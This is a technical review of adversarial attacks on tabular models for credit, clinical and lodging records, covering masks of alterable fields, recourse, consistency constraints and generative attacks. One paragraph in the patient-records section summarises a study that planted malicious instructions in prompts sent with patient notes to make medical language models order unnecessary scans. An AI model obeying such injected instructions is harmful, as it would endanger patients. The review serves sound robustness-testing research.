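Here a is the list of changes, +1 is the favourable decision and the cost measures how hard the changes are. An attacker runs almost the same search for a different purpose. For a linear model, integer programming, a method for problems with whole-number choices, either finds the lowest-cost solution on a grid of permitted changes or proves that there is none. Such a proof is stronger evidence than a failed attack, which may have missed a solution that exists.

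A single frozen field can make approval impossible, as in this example adapted from one of their proofs. Suppose a model gives one point for each of three yes-or-no fields that an applicant can change, subtracts two points for a past default and approves anyone with three points. An applicant who has never defaulted can reach three points, but one who has defaulted can reach only one and will be rejected whatever they change.

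Ustun and colleagues found something similar in data on 30,000 credit-card customers. They assumed that people could change only their spending, their payments and their education, and that education could only rise. They trained nine logistic regressions with increasingly heavy penalties, which removed more fields from the model. The error on test data barely changed, but under the heavier penalties some people had no recourse. The median person with recourse had to move some field by at least 39 percentiles, up from 20 under a light penalty. The researchers traced the lack of recourse to a field recording whether the customer had *ever* defaulted, and suggested recording only recent defaults.

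A permanent mark against past defaulters also makes a model harder to manipulate, and Ustun and colleagues accept that a lender may want to keep immutable fields for that reason. This aim conflicts with helping people improve their position. *Counterfactual Training* (2026) helps them by training models to be less sensitive to immutable features relative to mutable ones, but a lender mainly worried about manipulation would want a model that relies more on the immutable ones.

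The software in *Explaining Black-Box Models through Counterfactuals* offers a simpler version of action sets, with four settings for each field: free to move either way, increase only, decrease only, or frozen. Age can only increase, and the time left before a deadline can only decrease. A gradient attack could enforce the increase-only setting by resetting the field to its original value whenever it falls below that value. Blocking every downward step would be too strict, because the attack could then never correct a step that went too far up.

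These limits apply to real changes, and an applicant who lies may face the opposite limits. An applicant can leave a doctorate off a form even though they can't lose the degree itself. Falsely claiming a doctorate is harder if the lender asks for a certificate. A mask for a dishonest applicant might therefore allow the change that a recourse tool forbids.

### How published masks differ

Mathov and colleagues tested their attack on loan applications to the lender Home Credit, records of intensive-care patients and Airbnb listings in US cities. They froze a very different share of the fields in each:

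| Dataset | All fields | Frozen fields | Share frozen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Home Credit | 52 | 22 | 42% |
| Intensive care | 126 | 81 | 64% |
| Airbnb | 157 | 48 | 31% |

The percentages are probably right, but they assume that both counts refer to the same list of fields. Mathov and colleagues dropped near-duplicate fields and fields with many missing values before training, and do not say whether they counted the frozen fields before or after. The low share for Airbnb makes sense because 133 of its 157 fields are categorical, and most of those record whether a property has some amenity.

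Kireev, Kulynych and Troncoso (2023), in *Adversarial Robustness for Tabular Data through Cost and Utility Awareness*, also used Home Credit data, but let the attacker change 28 of 33 fields, freezing only 15% compared with 42% for Mathov and colleagues. Some of the gap may come from the choice of fields, because Kireev and colleagues kept those that had worked best in a public prediction competition. But the teams also disagreed about what an attacker can change. Mathov and colleagues list credit history as an example of an immutable feature, while Kireev and colleagues allow changes to credit scores from outside agencies, at a price. They also allow changes to education, family status and having children, assuming that an attacker might forge documents or permanently change their circumstances.

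Two studies of Lending Club data also differ on which fields can change. *FraudBench* lists the loan amount, income, purpose and term as fields a borrower can influence. *Adversarial Training for Tabular Credit Scoring* allows changes to income and purpose but freezes the amount and term, although applicants normally choose both. It also allows changes to the balance on the applicant's revolving credit, such as credit cards, and to the share of their credit limit in use. An applicant could lower both by paying off debt, but might not be able to misreport them if the lender gets the figures from a credit bureau.

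Studies differ on whether location is immutable. *Tabular Diffusion Counterfactual Explanations* uses it as the standard example of an immutable feature, and Mathov and colleagues give a person's address as an example. The Lending Club study that froze the loan amount lets applicants change their zip code. Kireev and colleagues assign a cost to changing fields that record whether someone lives, works and is registered in the same city.

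He et al. are inconsistent within a single paper. They name age as an immutable feature in their definition, but they checked only race, sex and marital status in the altered records from the Adult dataset. Marital status can change, so its inclusion must rest on ethical or practical grounds.

### What happens when the mask is wrong

Freezing a field that attackers can change makes a model look safer than it is, because the test leaves out attacks that would work. Leaving open a field that they cannot change has the opposite effect, and a lender might reject a good model because of attacks that no applicant could carry out.

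How much such a mistake matters depends on how heavily the model relies on the field. In the linear model that Goodfellow and colleagues analysed, frozen fields add nothing to the shift in the score. If the nine fields of the loan record have an average weight of 1 and ε is 0.3, an attack can shift the score by 2.7 with every field open. A mask that leaves four fields open reduces this to 1.2 if all the weights are equal. The attack can still shift the score by 2.4 if those four fields have weights of 2 each, but by only 0.12 if they have weights of 0.1. The number of frozen fields is therefore a poor measure of how much protection they give.

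A mask can exclude realistic attacks while allowing unrealistic ones. If Lending Club took revolving balances from a credit bureau, the mask that froze the loan amount but let the balance change had both errors. There is no reason to expect them to cancel out.

Leaving a doubtful field open is the more cautious choice when trying to show that a model is robust. Opening a field only adds to the attacker's options, so a model that withstands every possible attack under a loose mask also withstands every attack under a stricter one. This guarantee applies to the best possible attack, but real algorithms can behave differently. On the Lending Club data in *FraudBench*, adding a mask increased the number of successful attacks that broke no rules.

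Ustun and colleagues recommend running a recourse audit twice, first with a field frozen and then with it open, to see how much the result depends on that field. The same approach would work for attacks. If the attack's success rate hardly changes between the two runs, the disagreement over whether to freeze the field doesn't matter much for that model.

Other disagreements arise because a mask has only two values. Kireev and colleagues let an attacker change both the weekday of a loan application and the applicant's education, so a mask would give each a 1, although changing the weekday takes almost no effort and changing the education might require a forged diploma. A mask also doesn't distinguish raising an income by $500 from raising it by $50,000. It doesn't add up the effort across changes either, so an attacker who can make one difficult change can make five just as freely.

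Using 0.5 for difficult fields would not solve the problem, because it would halve each step of an attack such as PGD but not the total change the budget allows. In *Adversarial Training for Tabular Credit Scoring*, PGD took 40 steps of 0.01 with a budget of 0.1. Forty half-sized steps would add up to 0.2, twice the budget, so a difficult field could still end up as far from its original value as any other. To reflect difficulty, a limit has to apply to the total change in each field and add up across fields, as the prices set by Kireev and colleagues do.

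## Who can alter and who checks credit, clinical and listing records

To decide whether a field deserves a 0 or a 1 in a mask, a tester has to know how its value gets into the record. Somebody supplies the value, and somebody else may compare it with the truth. An attacker can change the fact itself, as when a borrower pays off a credit card, or leave the fact alone and misreport it. These fields from a loan application show how the two options differ:

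| | Applicant can change the fact | Applicant cannot change the fact |
|---|---|---|
| Applicant writes the entry | Income, housing | Age, past bankruptcies |
| Somebody else writes the entry | Open credit accounts, card balances | Date of first loan |

The date of the first loan is the only entry an applicant can never alter, since they can leave even a past bankruptcy off the form.

The timing of a check matters too. If an employer contradicts the stated salary a month after the lender has paid out, the lender learns of the lie too late to prevent the model's mistake.

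### What borrowers and lenders supply

The applicant usually supplies the income, purpose, amount and term in a loan record, while the other fields come from a credit bureau or the lender. The amount and term are requests, so they cannot be false. The purpose is a statement about the future, which a lender can hardly check before paying out. Verification makes the most difference for income, because payslips or tax records can confirm it if the lender asks for them.

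*Borrower Misreporting and Loan Performance* (Garmaise, 2015) found evidence that borrowers misstate such fields. Significantly more mortgage borrowers reported assets just above a round number than just below it. There is no reason for people's true wealth to cluster just above $100,000, for example, so some of these borrowers had probably overstated their assets. Those above a threshold were almost 25 percentage points more likely to fall behind on their payments, in a sample where the average delinquency rate was 20%. Among applicants whose assets nobody had verified, the increase was more than 40 points.

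This pattern doesn't show which borrowers lied. Lenders may also have skipped verification for applicants who differed in other ways, so the lack of a check may not explain all of the larger gap. Still, a change from $98,000 to $101,000 would be tiny by any of the usual distance measures, and here it was associated with a much higher risk. Garmaise found that including such cues in a risk model helped it detect delinquencies but also led it to misclassify some safe loans.

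Financial intermediaries, as well as borrowers, misstate loan data. Piskorski, Seru and Witkin (2015), in *Asset Quality Misrepresentation by Financial Intermediaries*, found false information about the borrower's housing equity in the disclosures for 7–14% of the mortgages that intermediaries sold on. Those loans defaulted at a rate 70% higher than similar ones. The false entries probably arose late in the chain between borrower and investor. An investor who tests a model against dishonest borrowers would therefore be using the wrong mask of alterable fields, because the seller can rewrite fields that the borrower never touches.

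High default rates are weaker evidence of falsified records. *Liars Loan*, a study of mortgage lending, reports that brokers were paid mainly by the number of loans they arranged, so they had little reason to care about repayment. But it attributes up to three-quarters of the gap in delinquency between broker and bank loans to visible differences between the borrowers, such as their credit scores.

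### A bank that re-examines only rejections

*Search-Based Adversarial Testing and Improvement of Constrained Credit Scoring Systems* (Ghamizi, Cordy and colleagues, 2020) describes an attack on a working system at BGL BNP Paribas, a bank in Luxembourg. When a payment would take a customer's account below zero, the system gathers data from about a dozen sources into a record with 46 fields. A random forest, which combines the votes of many decision trees, then approves or rejects the overdraft.

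Staff re-examine rejected requests and may overrule the model. Approved requests go through without human review, as in the fraud-detection system that Cartella and colleagues tested. The bank later checks whether the customer has repaid.

The team let the attacker alter 16 fields and froze the other 30, including the risk level that the bank assigns to each customer and any totals built up over time. Because a confidentiality agreement kept the real field names secret, outsiders cannot judge whether the team froze the right fields. The altered record also had to obey validity rules. In the paper's illustrative example, the indebtedness rate has to equal monthly repayments divided by monthly income.

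Three existing attacks misled the model, or a surrogate for it, on 17% to 80% of the requests, but every altered record broke a rule. The team then adapted one of the attacks to respect the mask and repair some rule violations as it ran. The adapted attack still produced no record that both misled the model and obeyed the rules.

Their own attack, CoEvA2, is a genetic algorithm. It takes a rejected request and creates 40 versions of it with random values in the alterable fields. In each generation it keeps the better half, combines pairs of survivors into new records and randomly changes some of their values. "Better" means a lower value of

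2p + d + 100/a + 1,000v,

where p is the model's probability for the correct answer, d is the ℓ2 distance from the original, a is the overdraft amount and v is the average rule violation, with the terms rescaled to be comparable. The weights reflect the bank's priorities. The team ran the search for 10,000 generations from each of 4,000 correctly rejected requests, and repeated the experiment with some of the terms removed:

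| Terms in the score | Obeyed the rules | Misled the model | Both | Both, with an overdraft above 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All four | 58.9% | 27.1% | 17.2% | 8.45% |
| Without distance | 0% | 31.18% | 0% | 0% |
| Without amount | 100% | 18.79% | 18.79% | 0% |
| Rule violation only | 0% | 57.15% | 0% | 0% |

The percentages are shares of the starting requests, and the amounts are in currency units. Staying close to the original record unexpectedly helped the search satisfy the rules. The original obeys them, so nearby records are more likely to obey them too, and a search that moved further away never returned to records that did.

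The 8.45% success rate depends heavily on the frozen fields, which differ between customers, so the search succeeded from some accounts and failed from others. An attacker with a single account would usually fail, but one who could try many accounts would need about 12 on average to succeed.

The attack is less alarming than its success rate suggests, for two reasons. First, the search raised the overdrafts to 100 million currency units, the most that the system would authorise. Any employee would query that amount, so a rule sending very large approvals to staff would stop these records without changing the model. Second, the search scored up to 400,000 altered records for each starting request, about as many requests as the bank's system had handled in 30 months. No customer could submit that many, but an insider might run the search on a copy of the model, and an outsider might use a surrogate.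 Ghamizi and colleagues also found that the search satisfied the rules and reached the maximum amount within 200 generations, so a shorter search might be enough for some accounts.

The team then retrained the model on 4,000 of the successful records, with correct labels, and ran the attack again from 4,000 new requests, but it found no successful records. This is a good result for the bank, but the team tested only the same search with the same settings, and a different attack might still succeed.

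### Fields that the system computes

The bank's mask froze running totals because customers cannot enter them directly. In payment data, though, an attacker can often change a total by changing the transactions behind it. *Adversarial Training for Tabular Data with Attack Propagation* (Melo, 2023) separates the raw fields, some of which an attacker can manipulate directly, from the larger set of fields that the system computes from them for the model. Its method carries each change in a raw field through to the computed fields.

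Suppose someone has used a card for three payments today, of $20, $30 and $100. A fourth payment of $250 makes the day's average $100. Changing that payment to $90 lowers the average to $60. The tester should recalculate the average after each change, as with the loan instalment.

Freezing the fields that an attacker cannot influence protects some models much more than others. *FraudBench* measures this on two datasets with the area under the precision–recall curve, a score from 0 to 1 for how well a model picks out rare positive cases. On online payments, the neural network scored 0.433 on unaltered records and 0.079 under an attack that repaired categorical fields but had no mask. When a mask froze the fields outside the attacker's control, the model scored 0.412. On Lending Club loans, the attack cut the score from 0.308 to 0.105 with or without the mask, because the fields borrowers could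 change were enough to mislead the model. The payments mask was deliberately conservative about which fields an attacker could change. If real fraudsters can influence more fields than it allowed, the score of 0.412 overstates how well the model would withstand an attack.

### Patient records

Patients write little of their own medical record. They describe symptoms, habits and past illnesses, while monitors and laboratories supply measurements and clinicians enter diagnoses and prescriptions. Staff or software translate the diagnoses into standard codes, such as ICD-9, an older edition of the International Classification of Diseases. A patient could hide a smoking habit but could not easily alter a blood test result. Clinicians and coding staff can write far more of the record, so a test against a dishonest provider needs to allow changes to many more fields.

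Providers may also have more to gain. *Key Technology Considerations in Developing and Deploying Machine Learning Models*, a review of machine learning in radiology, predicts that algorithms may soon govern or assist many decisions about diagnosis, reimbursement and insurance. If payment depends on the diagnosis code, a hospital has a reason to choose the better-paid of two defensible codes. The facts about the patient stay the same and both codes may fit, so the chosen code is not clearly a false entry. An auditor who compares it with the clinical notes might disagree with the choice but be unable to call it fraud.

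Software that assigns the codes makes it possible to alter them indirectly. *Adversarial Attacks Against Deep Learning Systems for ICD-9 Code Assignment* (Raja and Tuwani, 2020) describes attacks on a model that reads discharge summaries and predicts which of the 50 most common codes apply. In preliminary results, changes that looked like ordinary typing errors in fewer than 3% of the words significantly reduced the model's performance. Someone without access to the code field could therefore still influence it by changing the text, much as a cardholder influences a daily average.

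Most of the other attacks on health records alter measurements or codes directly. In *Identify Susceptible Locations in Medical Records via Adversarial Attacks*, Sun, Tang and colleagues (2018) used 37,559 intensive care records, each with 19 vital signs and laboratory values over 48 hours. Their model predicted whether the patient would die in hospital. The attack could alter any value at any hour, but a penalty on the total change left most entries unchanged. The team wanted few changes because making many at once could give the patient the signs of a disease they never had.

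For more than half of the patients whom the model correctly expected to survive, the attack reversed the prediction by changing about 3% of the entries (roughly 27 of 912). No value changed by more than 15% of its range. If sodium ranged from 125 to 155 in the data, for instance, it would change by at most 4.5 units. Predictions of death were harder to reverse.

To choose the best altered record for each patient, Sun and colleagues used the score

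D = √(M² + 2P²),

where M is the largest single change and P is the share of entries changed. They doubled the weight on P because they cared more about keeping the changes few. At the values they report, the formula does the opposite. With M = 0.15 and P = 0.03, the first term is 0.0225 and the second only 0.0018, so D is about 0.156. Doubling the number of altered entries raises it to 0.172, while doubling the largest change raises it to 0.303.

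Hardly any outsider could make these changes, since all 19 values come from monitors or laboratories. The team wanted to show clinicians where a measurement error would do the most damage, not to model a forger. For that purpose it makes sense to let every value change, although real errors are unlikely to fall in exactly the 27 most harmful places. The team had also filled gaps in the data with averages, so the attack could alter some numbers that nobody had measured.

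Later attacks altered codes instead of measurements, and a code cannot change by a small amount. *Longitudinal Adversarial Attack on Electronic Health Records Data* (2019) describes a method that makes as few changes as possible and picks them to lower the chance of detection. It cut the area under the precision–recall curve from 0.5 to 0.08 for models that use attention, which gives more weight to the more relevant parts of a patient's history. *MedAttacker* (Ye, Luo and colleagues, 2021) describes an attack that chooses a visit and then a code within that visit. It caps the number of altered codes and allows swaps only within the same ICD-9 category. The attack used only the model's outputs, but on dementia data it did better than the 2019 method, which had full access to the model.

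Counting changes is a crude way to judge whether a clinician would notice them, because swapping one code for a closely related one matters less than deleting a cancer diagnosis. *SurvAttack* (Nayebi Kerdabadi, Hadizadeh Moghaddam and colleagues, 2024) measures clinical similarity instead. A neural network converts the original and altered histories into vectors, and the attack stops if their similarity falls below 0.90, where 1 means that the vectors point in the same direction. The attack may remove, replace or add codes. A new code must be closely related to one already in the record and often appear alongside it in other patients. The second condition excludes pairs such as type 1 and type 2 diabetes, which are close in the classification but almost never occur together.

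The attacked models ranked patients by how soon they would develop acute kidney injury. The usual measure, the concordance index, is the share of comparable pairs that a model puts in the right order, so guessing gives about 0.5. When the attack altered the records of all 3,549 test patients, the index for one model, DeepSurv, fell from 0.69 to 0.06, almost completely reversing the ranking. Most of these patients had no recorded kidney injury, and the attack made them look more urgent than the patients who had one. When the test included only patients with a recorded injury, which the team considered closer to a real attack, the index fell from 0.55, barely better than guessing, to 0.41.

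Both results assume an attacker who can rewrite everybody's medical history and knows who will fall ill first. The measure of similarity is also open to doubt. It came from a network trained to predict survival, and no clinicians reviewed the altered records. The attack most often added the code for a heart attack, which appeared in 12.4% of attacks. The patients must already have had a related code, so the addition is less implausible than it sounds. But a heart attack normally leaves records of tests, treatment and bills, and a doctor would probably question their absence.

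Nayebi Kerdabadi and colleagues found that their attack concentrated on the most recent visit, and Sun and colleagues found that recent measurements were the most useful to alter. Old entries are harder to rewrite in practice, since other staff have already read them and an insurer may have paid for them. A mask that froze everything before the current visit would be more realistic, but much of both attacks would probably still work.

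If a language model reads the record, an attacker may not need to alter it. In *Adversarial prompt and fine-tuning attacks threaten medical large language models*, researchers tested three OpenAI models, the newest being GPT-4o, on 1,200 patient notes. They put malicious instructions, such as ones to make the model order unnecessary scans, in the prompt that accompanied each note, where a mask over the patient's data gives no protection.

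### Lodging listings

Hosts write most of a listing. They tick amenities from a list, state the number of beds and set the price. Guests supply the ratings, and the platform can calculate figures such as a host's response time. A host can tick "coffee maker" falsely or buy one and then tick it, so a mask should treat amenities as changeable either way.

Mathov and colleagues give the size of a property as an example of an immutable feature. The building's size is fixed, but a host can still exaggerate it in the listing, and few guests will measure the property to check. Large exaggerations are riskier because they may not match the photographs or the number of rooms. A false location is even harder to maintain, since guests have to find the property.

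Guests are often the best check on a listing, but they arrive after the platform's model has scored it. Their bad reviews may eventually get a false amenity corrected. A new listing has no reviews, so its score depends almost entirely on what the host entered. Researchers could justify a stricter mask for platforms that inspect properties or ask for documents before publication than for those that rely on complaints.

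The table below gives likely mask values for typical fields. It assumes a dishonest applicant for credit records and a dishonest host for listings, and it treats patients and providers separately for clinical records. Fields marked "Recalculate" are calculated from other fields.

| Record | Field | Who supplies it | Who can check it | Likely mask value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Credit | Income | Applicant | Lender, from payslips or tax records | 1, unless the lender always verifies it |
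| Credit | Purpose | Applicant | Lender, mostly after paying out | 1 |
| Credit | Amount and term | Applicant | No fact to check | 1 |
| Credit | Open accounts | Credit bureau | Bureau and other lenders | 0 for false entries, 1 for real changes |
| Credit | Instalment | Lender | Lender's software | Recalculate |
| Credit | Spending totals | Bank's software | Bank, from transactions | Recalculate |
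| Clinical | Symptoms and habits | Patient | Clinician, sometimes with tests | 1 for patients and providers |
| Clinical | Vital signs and laboratory values | Monitors and laboratories | Clinician, by repeating the test | 0 for patients, 1 for staff who can edit them |
| Clinical | Diagnosis codes | Clinician, coder or software | Auditor or insurer, often later | 0 for patients, 1 for providers |
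| Listing | Amenities | Host | Guests, after arrival | 1 |
| Listing | Property size | Host | Platform, from documents; guests, roughly | 0 if the platform verifies it, otherwise 1 |
| Listing | Location | Host | Platform and guests | 0 |
| Listing | Ratings | Guests | Platform | 0 |

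## Whether the altered record could describe a real case

Hosts enter the number of guests in a listing, so a mask would normally let that field change. The mask would not stop an attack from turning a studio for two into a studio for twelve.

Suppose that, of 1,000 listings in the same price band, 100 are studios and 50 sleep twelve. If size and capacity were unrelated, about five listings would be both (1,000 × 0.10 × 0.05), but none is. An attack that raises a studio's capacity to twelve alters a single field, to a value that 5% of the listings have. A check of each field alone would accept the altered listing, but most people who read it would doubt that a studio could sleep twelve.

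Mathov and colleagues exclude such records with a requirement they call consistency. Let X be a record drawn at random from the real data, x* the altered record and y its true label. Then x* is ε-consistent if

P(X = x* | y) > ε.

The altered record must make up more than a share ε of the real records with the same true label, which for a listing here is its price band. The share of studios for twelve is 0, so the altered listing fails for any choice of ε.

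A record can be impossible because of a single value, such as a fractional number of children, or a combination of values, such as a year of birth later than the year of death. Mathov and colleagues call a record valid if it is consistent and leaves the immutable features unchanged. They have no separate condition for rules because a record that breaks a correct rule should already have a probability of zero.

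A count of zero doesn't prove that a combination is impossible, though, because the combination may only be rare. If 0.3% of all listings in the price band were studios for twelve, a sample of 1,000 would still contain none about one time in 20.

### Why the comparison uses the true label

A record can be common in the data as a whole but rare among people with a given outcome. Suppose a lender has files on 10,000 past loans, of which 9,000 were repaid and 1,000 were not, and that two profiles each appear 100 times:

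| | Repaid | Defaulted | Share of all loans | Share of defaults |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Profile A | 90 | 10 | 1% | 1% |
| Profile B | 99 | 1 | 1% | 0.1% |

An attack starts from the record of someone who will default. With ε at 0.5%, it is allowed to turn the record into profile A but not profile B. Without the condition on y, both changes would be allowed.

The condition excludes changes that alter the facts as well as the record, as when an applicant acquires profile B by actually paying off debts. Few researchers take this precaution. A 2025 review by Dyrmishi and colleagues found that only 6 of 53 studies tried to preserve the true label, and 11 considered whether the altered record looked plausible.

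The condition is harder to justify when the applicant lies, because a false entry doesn't change the true label. The loan officer doesn't know who will default and can compare the application only with all the others, among which profile B is as common as profile A. P(X = x*) is therefore the better measure for judging what a checker would notice. Kireev and colleagues go further and argue that preserving the label is the wrong requirement for tabular data, because an attacker who gets what they want with an achievable record is a threat whether or not the label changes.

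A consistent altered record does not prove that the model has a fault. If nine out of ten people with the same profile repay, a good model would approve them all and accept some losses.

### What a higher threshold does

Raising ε makes the surviving records more typical, and so harder to notice, but leaves fewer of them. Suppose the 100 studios in the example have these capacities:

| Guests | Studios | Share of the 1,000 listings |
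|---|---|---|
| 2 | 70 | 0.070 |
| 3 | 20 | 0.020 |
| 4 | 9 | 0.009 |
| 6 | 1 | 0.001 |
| 12 | 0 | 0 |

With the threshold ε at 0.0005, an attack on a studio for two can raise its capacity as high as six. At 0.005 the limit is four, and at 0.05 the attack can't change the capacity at all. If the model moves the studio to another price band only at a capacity of six or more, the attack succeeds only when ε is 0.0005.

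A higher threshold also makes the search harder, because the permitted records may form separate groups, such as studios for two and large houses for twelve. To move between these groups, a search that changes one field at a time has to pass through a combination that almost never occurs, either a studio for twelve or a large house for two. Mathov and colleagues acknowledge this trade-off and note that the search may never reach a solution.

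Choosing the probability threshold ε is difficult for real datasets. Twenty yes-or-no amenities allow 1,048,576 combinations. If all were equally common, each would have a probability below one in a million, and a threshold of 0.0005 would reject every genuine listing. The Airbnb data that Mathov and colleagues used have 133 categorical fields and only about 57,000 listings, so almost any listing is unique. For continuous fields, the probability of any exact value is zero, so the definition needs a probability density instead. A tester could set ε so that, for example, 95% of genuine records pass, which would at least tie the threshold to the data. Mathov and colleagues set no value for ε in their experiments.

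### From a record to an attack

P(X = x* | y) is hard to calculate for a record with dozens of fields, so Mathov and colleagues replaced the requirement with something easier to compute. They assume the attacker has access to the target model's training data.

They first train an embedding network, f, which turns each record into a short list of numbers. It learns from a triplet loss, which compares three records at a time: an anchor, a record with the same label and a record with a different one. The loss is

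max(0, d(anchor, same) − d(anchor, different) + m),

where d is the distance between two embeddings and m is a margin. It falls to zero once the record with the different label is further from the anchor by at least m. Training uses the hardest triplets in each batch of 32 records, pairing each anchor with the most distant record of the same label and the nearest one of a different label. Airbnb prices have no classes, so the team sorted them into equally full bins for this step.

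They then fix the embedding network, f, and train a one-layer classifier, C, on its output. Together, f and C form the surrogate model, which predicts almost as well as the best tree model. On Home Credit, its area under the ROC curve, which measures how well a model ranks defaulters above other borrowers, was 0.73, compared with 0.75 for the tree model.

The attack looks for the record x* that minimises

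L(C(f(x*)), y) + ‖f(x) − f(x*)‖₂.

Here L is low when the surrogate gives the wrong answer, and the second term keeps the embedding close to where it started. Each round has four steps:

1. Compute the gradient of the surrogate's error and select the mutable feature with the largest entry, leaving out features selected earlier.
2. Use an optimiser to calculate a step for every feature selected so far.
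3. Add those steps to the record.
4. Project each value onto its permitted set or range.

For a listing, the first round might select the capacity and raise it from 2 to 4.3, which the projection rounds to 4. If the predicted price has not moved far enough, the next round might select the hot tub field and adjust both fields. The attack stops when the surrogate's predicted price has moved far enough or when every mutable feature has been selected.

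### High success on the surrogate, less on tree models

Mathov and colleagues attacked 500 records from each of three datasets. They tried to change the predicted label, which was default for Home Credit and death for the intensive-care data. On Airbnb, they tried to push the logarithm of the predicted price more than 0.75 from the true value. If the logarithm is natural, the predicted price had to be more than twice the true price or less than half of it.

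They also submitted the altered records to three tree models, first as they were and then after adapting the attack to each target. The adapted attack chose which fields to alter by their importance in the target model instead of by the surrogate's gradient.

| | Home Credit | Intensive care | Airbnb |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success on the surrogate | 98.2% | 94.4% | 99.8% |
| Average number of fields changed | 2.27 | 3.51 | 5.28 |
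| Of these, categorical | 1.60 | 1.80 | 4.33 |
| Transfer to gradient boosting | 38.3% | 27.0% | 14.4% |
| The same, adapted | 44.3% | 36.3% | 29.8% |
| Transfer to random forest | 35.9% | 20.4% | 18.8% |
| The same, adapted | 42.2% | 36.3% | 32.9% |
| Transfer to decision tree | 38.2% | 23.6% | 21.4% |
| The same, adapted | 47.5% | 60.5% | 31.5% |

Most of the altered records differed from the originals in only one or two fields, though a minority with many changes raised the averages. By contrast, the image-style attacks that He and colleagues tested in 2024 altered nearly every numeric field.

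The real number may be higher, because the team kept only one of any two fields whose correlation was above 0.95 or below −0.95. A clerk may still see both fields, so an attacker would have to change the dropped one too or leave a visible contradiction.

Most of the changes were to categorical fields, which the team had numbered with consecutive integers. The attack therefore ranked fields by gradients that depend on an arbitrary order. These gradients describe the surrogate, which learned from the same numbering, but they are a much poorer guide to a tree model, which can split the categories differently. This may be one reason so few of the changes transferred.

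Mathov and colleagues conclude that models trained on tables are "still equally susceptible to adversarial examples". Their results support this for neural networks like the surrogate, but tree models, which they describe as the usual choice for such data, resisted most of the attacks that ignored the target's structure. The adapted attack did better but needs the target's feature importances, which a bank would not normally publish.

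Even the lower figures may overstate the attack's effect, since the team did not report how often the tree models misclassified the same 500 records before any change. *Attacking Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) helps with this problem by comparing an optimised attack on network-traffic data with random noise of the same size. At the largest budget on one dataset, XGBoost, a gradient-boosting model, misclassified 64.7% of the records under attack and 26.1% under noise alone. The study also covers tabular foundation models, which are pre-trained networks that label new records by reference to a set of examples. One of these, TabICL, misclassified nearly as many records under noise as under attack at the larger budgets on the other dataset.

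### The unmeasured requirement

Mathov and colleagues never measured whether the altered records were consistent, so these success rates may include inconsistent ones. The projection in the fourth step guarantees only that each value occurs somewhere in the data, and they acknowledge that the combination of values may still have a probability of zero. A studio apartment listed as accommodating twelve people would pass, as would their own example of a person whose death comes before their birth.

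The embedding therefore has to keep the fields in agreement, and it is poorly suited to this. The triplet loss trains the network to separate labels, using only real records, so the network never learns where to place an impossible one. A studio for twelve people might land close to a studio for two. The Home Credit network also reduces 52 fields to four numbers, so very different records must share almost the same embedding. A short distance between embeddings suggests that the network treats two records alike, but it is hardly evidence that the altered one could exist.

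Mathov and colleagues left it to future work to find better ways to preserve and measure the links between fields. Standard tests have been slow to adopt such measures. AURORA, the testing tool from *Realistic Robustness Evaluation of Tabular Data Driven Models*, penalises malformed categories and large distances from the original record, but not unlikely combinations, such as a studio flat that sleeps twelve. *Attacking Tabular Foundation Models* let every feature change, and warns that the altered records that succeed may not correspond to network traffic that anyone could send.

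### Learning what real records look like

One way to estimate P(X = x* | y) is to train a generative model, which learns the patterns in a dataset and uses them to produce new records. Mathov and colleagues suggest CTGAN, a generative adversarial network (GAN) designed for tables with mixed types of field. In a GAN, one network generates records while a second is trained to distinguish them from real ones. A GAN has no formula for the probability of a given record, so a tester would have to estimate it from a large number of generated records.

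The invented records are often impossible. Stoian, Dyrmishi and colleagues (2024), in *How Realistic Is Your Synthetic Data?*, checked the output of five generators against known rules, such as that a patient's highest haemoglobin reading can't be below the lowest. At least one rule was broken by 99.9% of the records CTGAN generated from intensive-care data and 11.8% of those it generated from Lending Club loans. The intensive-care data apparently came from the same source that Mathov and colleagues used.

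CTGAN may still have learned something about patients despite the 99.9% figure. If a dataset had 30 unrelated rules and each failed in 15% of the records, more than 99% of the records would break at least one. But a generator that so often puts the highest reading below the lowest is a poor test of whether an altered patient record could be real. The problem persists in later work. Stoian and Giunchiglia (2025), in *Beyond the convexity assumption*, tested generators in 25 settings and found that in 13 of them over half the records broke a rule, including five in which every record did.

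Dyrmishi, Stoian and colleagues (2024), in *Deep generative models as an adversarial attack strategy for tabular machine learning*, adapted four generative models to take a real record and output an altered one. They added two terms to the usual training objective, one to mislead the target model and one to keep the change small. An altered record counted as a success only if it misled the model, stayed within a distance limit and obeyed the dataset's rules.

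Of the four generators, only the oldest design, WGAN, worked well. On phishing links, it raised the error of one neural network from 4% to 73%. TVAE, based on a different kind of generator, did worse than no attack on a credit dataset called HELOC. It produced rule-compliant errors for only 18% of records, while the same network misjudged 28% of the unaltered records. On the intensive-care data, none of the four produced such errors for more than 4% of records, although the ordinary error rate was about 20%. Repairing the rule violations afterwards helped considerably, but MOEVA, a genetic search developed from the attack on the Luxembourg bank's overdraft system, still had the highest success rate in 9 of 12 comparisons. The advantage of a trained generator is speed, since WGAN produced its altered records in a tenth of a second or less.

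### Moving through a learned space

*Crafting Imperceptible On-Manifold Adversarial Attacks for Tabular Data* (He et al., 2025) takes a different approach. The manifold in the title is the region where real records lie. The method uses a variational autoencoder (VAE), in which an encoder network compresses a record into a latent code of 8 or 16 numbers and a decoder network rebuilds the record from that code. Training penalises errors in the rebuilt record and keeps the codes clustered around zero, so that small changes to a code should produce other realistic records. Another term in the training loss separates the codes by label.

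To attack a record, the method computes its code z and searches for a shift δ that minimises

λ · max(0, s(true) − s(other)) + ‖δ‖².

Here s(true) is the model's score for the true label, s(other) is its highest score for any other label, and λ sets the balance between misleading the model and staying close to z. The search takes up to 300 steps, and the decoder turns z + δ into the altered record. If real studios sleep few people, the decoder has learned to produce "studio" and a low capacity together, so a shift towards a higher capacity should also change the property type.

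The team compared this attack with FGSM, which alters the fields directly, on up to 500 records per dataset. They counted a record as an outlier if its latent code lay too far from the average code, measured by Mahalanobis distance. These are the results for a standard neural network:

| Dataset | FGSM: success | FGSM: outliers | VAE attack: success | VAE attack: outliers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | 95.8% | 78.2% | 51.0% | 16.5% |
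| Phishing | 94.6% | 100% | 98.0% | 17.8% |
| German Credit | 98.7% | 78.0% | 9.4% | 0% |
| Electricity prices | 59.6% | 0% | 80.2% | 3.0% |
| Handwritten digits | 77.0% | 0% | 90.8% | 5.5% |
| Forest cover | 92.4% | 100% | 88.7% | 36.1% |

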